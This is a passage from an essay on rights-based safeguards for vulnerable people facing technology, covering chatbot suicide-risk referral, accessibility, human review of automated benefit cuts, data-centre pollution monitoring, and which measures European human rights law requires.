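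The number of crises a system misses in real life is harder to measure, because nobody reads the conversations it marks as safe. *Beyond Simulations* (2026) describes a method in which clinicians read 600 randomly chosen conversations. If they find no missed danger, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 600, or 0.5%. That may be reassuring for a therapy app, where many users are in trouble, but it would mean little for a general chatbot, where crises are rare enough that a system could easily miss every one and still pass this test.

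Detecting that a user is at risk helps only if the referral that follows is effective. In 2007 Madelyn Gould and colleagues reported that suicidal callers to American crisis lines were less suicidal by the end of the call, but the study had no comparison group, and those callers had chosen to call. No published study appears to show how many people call after a chatbot gives them the number. California's reporting rule will not fill this gap, because from July 2027 companies must report how often they issued a referral but not what happened next. A high count could mean that many users were in danger or that the filter was oversensitive.

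An emergency contact may work better for someone who would never call a stranger. In May 2026 OpenAI introduced Trusted Contact, an optional feature that connects ChatGPT users struggling with suicidal thoughts to someone they have chosen. According to NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026), a person already in crisis may find it hard to set up, so Daniel would need to name his sister in one of his better weeks. He would also have to accept that software might tell her something he had told no one else. Some people will avoid the feature or stop being candid for that reason.

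Adam's Law requires a company to keep relevant records for at least three years if it knows that a child has died or seriously harmed themselves because of conversations with its chatbot. This safeguard could matter greatly after a death because investigators and families often lack such evidence.

### Disabled and older people

The UN disability convention requires states to make information technology accessible, including services that private companies offer to the public. In the EU, the European Accessibility Act has required phones, banking and online shopping to be accessible since June 2025, and the AI Act will require the same of high-risk AI systems from December 2027. The European Convention on Human Rights is far less demanding. In *Glaisen v. Switzerland* (2019), the Strasbourg Court rejected a wheelchair user's complaint about a cinema that had refused to admit him, finding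 that Article 8 gave him no right to enter that particular cinema.

Accessibility laws have had limited success so far. The American non-profit WebAIM checks a million popular home pages every year, and in 2025 its software found accessibility failures on 94.8% of them, most often text with too little contrast. Someone with poor sight may be unable to read a crisis notice in pale grey letters. Accessible design takes nothing away from other users. It can cost a company a lot if it has to rebuild a product, but much less if it plans for accessibility from the start.

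A system can meet a technical standard and still fail the people concerned, so it is important to test it with them. The Canadian design researcher Jutta Treviranus tested software for driverless cars on a simulation of a friend who moves her wheelchair backwards by pushing with her feet. In the simulation, the software drove into her. After its developers trained it on more pictures of wheelchair users, it drove into her with greater confidence, because most people in wheelchairs do not move that way. This is one researcher's account of early software, but it describes a danger that good average crash rates would hide. The disability convention requires governments to consult disabled people when they make laws, but it doesn't oblige carmakers to test their software with them.

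Supported decision-making is for people who find it hard to make a decision alone. A man with mild dementia who is choosing between two care plans might get a plain-language explanation, extra time and a friend on the call, but he would still make the choice himself. The UN disability committee wants states to replace guardianship with such support. The European Court of Human Rights has not gone as far. In *A.-M.V. v. Finland* (2017), it found no violation when a court-appointed mentor stopped a man with an intellectual disability from moving to the place where he wanted to live. Most of the evidence on supported decision-making comes from small pilot projects, whose participants often report feeling more in control. The main risk is that the supporter steers the decision. The method also takes staff time, which a call centre may not want to pay for.

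Many older people mainly want to reach a human being. In 2022 Carlos San Juan, a retired Spanish doctor with Parkinson's disease, collected more than 600,000 signatures for a petition asking banks to serve older customers in person, under the slogan "I'm old, not an idiot". A Spanish law of December 2025 requires large companies and providers of basic services to let customers speak to a person on request. EU data protection law also lets people ask for human intervention when software alone has made a decision that seriously affects them. The European Commission proposed loosening this rule in November 2025.

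Reaching a person helps only if that person can change the decision. In 2022, Ben Green examined 41 government policies on human oversight of algorithms and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require. They defer to the software when it is wrong and sometimes overrule it when it is right. A useful right to human review must therefore give the reviewer enough time, access to the underlying facts and authority to overturn the result.

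### People who depend on benefits or care

When Tammy Dobbs's care hours were cut in Arkansas, the urgent problem was the immediate loss of care. On paper, American law addresses this well. A state must normally give at least ten days' notice before it cuts someone's Medicaid services, and if the person requests a hearing before the cut takes effect, the services continue until the hearing is decided.

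Continuing a person's care until their appeal is heard is justified because the two possible mistakes are very unequal. Suppose a program cuts 20 hours of care a week, at $20 an hour, and the hearing takes ten weeks. If the cut was right, continuing the care costs the state $4,000, some of which it may try to recover. If the cut was wrong and took effect at once, a woman who cannot get out of bed alone would lose 200 hours of help, and no later payment would undo any bedsores that resulted. But this safeguard protects only people who understand the letter announcing the cut and reply within days, and the threat of having to repay the money deters people from using it. Automatically suspending every cut until somebody had reviewed it would protect more people, but it would cost more and delay justified corrections.

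Michigan provides some evidence that human review catches errors. Between 2013 and 2015, the state used a program called MiDAS to accuse people of unemployment benefit fraud. In 2017, its unemployment agency reviewed about 62,000 of these cases. Where the program had decided alone, 85% of the accusations were wrong, compared with 44% where staff had been involved. The cases may have differed in other ways, and a 44% error rate is still very high, but reviewing the accusations before imposing penalties would have spared many people wrongful punishment.

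Help with appeals matters most for people who would not otherwise appeal. In 2023 patients appealed only about 12% of private Medicare insurers' refusals of prior approval, according to the health research group KFF, and more than 80% of those appeals succeeded at least partly. Once people do appeal, a lawyer may add less than expected. James Greiner and Cassandra Pattanayak randomly offered free representation from Harvard law students to people in unemployment benefit appeals. Those who received the offer did not win significantly more often, and they waited longer for a decision. Many of those who received no offer found help elsewhere, and the judges in those hearings asked most of the questions. A cheap form letter that starts an appeal might therefore do more good per pound than a lawyer at the hearing.

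European human rights law supports some of these safeguards. Elaine McDonald, who had had a stroke, needed help to reach the toilet at night, and her London council decided to give her incontinence pads instead of a carer. In *McDonald v. the United Kingdom* (2014), the European Court of Human Rights found that Britain had violated Article 8 for about a year, because the cut did not follow her care assessment. For the period after the council reassessed her, the Court deferred to the authorities. A council that used a program to cut care without a proper assessment would have a weak case, but one that followed the procedure and still cut too much would probably win.

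The right to property is stricter about how quickly a state can withdraw a benefit. In *Moskal v. Poland* (2009), the authorities granted a mother a pension by mistake, and she gave up her job. When they noticed the error, they stopped the pension immediately, leaving her without an income. The Court held that she should not have had to bear the whole loss from the state's mistake. The same reasoning would have been a problem for a scheme like Robodebt, where the state also made the mistake.

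### Communities near data centres

The neighbours of a data centre are vulnerable mainly because they cannot avoid breathing the air around it. Consultation can give them a say before construction, when changing the plan still costs little. In *Taşkın and Others v. Turkey* (2004), a case about a gold mine that used cyanide, the Court said that Article 8 requires proper studies, public access to their results, and a way for residents to challenge the decision in court. The Aarhus Convention has similar rules on participation.

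There is little evidence that consultation alone reduces pollution. It can also lead companies to build plants in towns with fewer legal resources to oppose them, and it excludes people downwind in another jurisdiction, as it did residents of Memphis. Consulting everyone the exhaust is likely to reach would be fairer but slower.

Pollution limits do not depend on how well residents organise. In the EU, combustion plants with a total fuel input of 50 megawatts or more need a permit that sets emission limits, and the total includes backup generators on the same site. A good limit would also count "temporary" turbines, like those at Southaven, for as long as they are likely to run at any site. The developer pays for the equipment and will pass some of the cost on to customers.

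An emissions limit does little to protect people if only the polluter measures the emissions. Eric Zou found in 2021 that in American areas where official monitors ran one day in six, satellites recorded about 1.6% less air pollution on those days than on others, presumably because some polluters or local officials knew the schedule. Continuous monitoring by someone other than the operator, with results that residents can see, would remove the chance to cut pollution only on monitored days. It would barely affect privacy or freedom, though companies are reluctant to reveal how heavily they use their machines.

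### Protecting some people or everyone

Targeted protection can be strong, but it misses people who do not come forward. Suppose a chatbot has a special mode that reduces the risk by 60% for users who declare a problem. If only one in five users at serious risk does so, the total harm to this group falls by 12%. A milder default for all users that reduces the risk by 20% would cut the total harm by 18% if nine in ten of those at serious risk left it on, and they would not have to disclose a problem such as bereavement.

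Safe defaults also avoid creating a list of vulnerable people that somebody could steal or sell. They would have protected Daniel from the first night, before he knew he had a problem.

Adam's Law lets companies either check users' ages or give everyone the main protections for children. If a company skips the check, even adults are limited to two hours a day until the company actually knows that they are not children. Daniel might therefore have to prove his age to talk until three in the morning, but he would not have to mention his wife. Most companies will probably prefer to check ages, since the limit would severely restrict their most profitable customers.

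Defaults also restrict many people who were never in danger, and if companies make them mild enough for everyone to accept, they may achieve as little as TikTok's passcode did. The best candidates are changes that hardly anyone would mind, such as a feed with a stopping point or a companion chatbot that does not pressure users to stay when they say goodnight.

Some needs are too specific for default safeguards to meet. Making cars a little more cautious around everyone would not enable them to recognise a woman pushing her wheelchair backwards, and a person whose care is about to stop needs an official to look at her file. The ordinary product should be as safe as possible, with targeted help reserved for the needs it cannot meet and based on information that people have already given for that purpose.

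### Which of these do the rights require?

The table sorts the measures by their standing in European human rights law. "Supported" means a state could rely on the right to life or to integrity to justify the measure, but a court would probably not order it.

| Safeguard | Standing | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Legal protection and a remedy for children against serious abuse online | Required | Article 8, as in *K.U. v. Finland* |
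| Following the legal assessment before a cut to essential care | Required | Article 8, as in *McDonald* |
| Notice of a benefit cut and a chance to contest it in court | Required | Rights to a fair hearing and to property |
| Studies, public information and effective limits where pollution is serious | Required | Articles 2 and 8 |
| Accessible technology | Required by the disability convention | The European Convention demands much less |
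| Supported decision-making | Required by the disability convention | The European Court has accepted less |
| Crisis detection and referral in commercial chatbots | Supported | The danger is well documented, but states may choose their means |
| Limits on manipulative design for children | Supported | Mental integrity, though the threshold is uncertain |
| Continuing care until a human has reviewed the cut | Supported | Strongest where the loss would be sudden and serious |
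| Continuous independent monitoring near data centres | Supported | States must monitor serious pollution, but may choose how |
| A minimum age of 16, or a two-hour daily limit | Policy | No right implies a particular number |
| An emergency contact chosen in advance | Policy | Useful, but other measures could serve the same purpose |
| A human on the phone for ordinary customer service | Policy | A matter of consumer law unless health or income is at stake |

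Some of these measures could become duties. If good studies showed that referral by chatbots prevented suicides at little cost, a government that knew this and still didn't require it would find it harder to argue that it had taken reasonable steps. Detecting suicide risk within a state's own services is already closer to a duty, because a public hospital that uses a chatbot to talk to psychiatric patients has the same obligations to a suicidal patient as if a nurse had read the messages.

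Minimum ages could also be lowered. A government that bars children from a service restricts their freedom of expression and access to information, so it needs evidence that the restriction does some good. Australia's first results are too early to provide it. A state that copies Australia's law now should at least measure the effects as openly as Australia has, and be willing to change the age or the law if the benefits do not appear.
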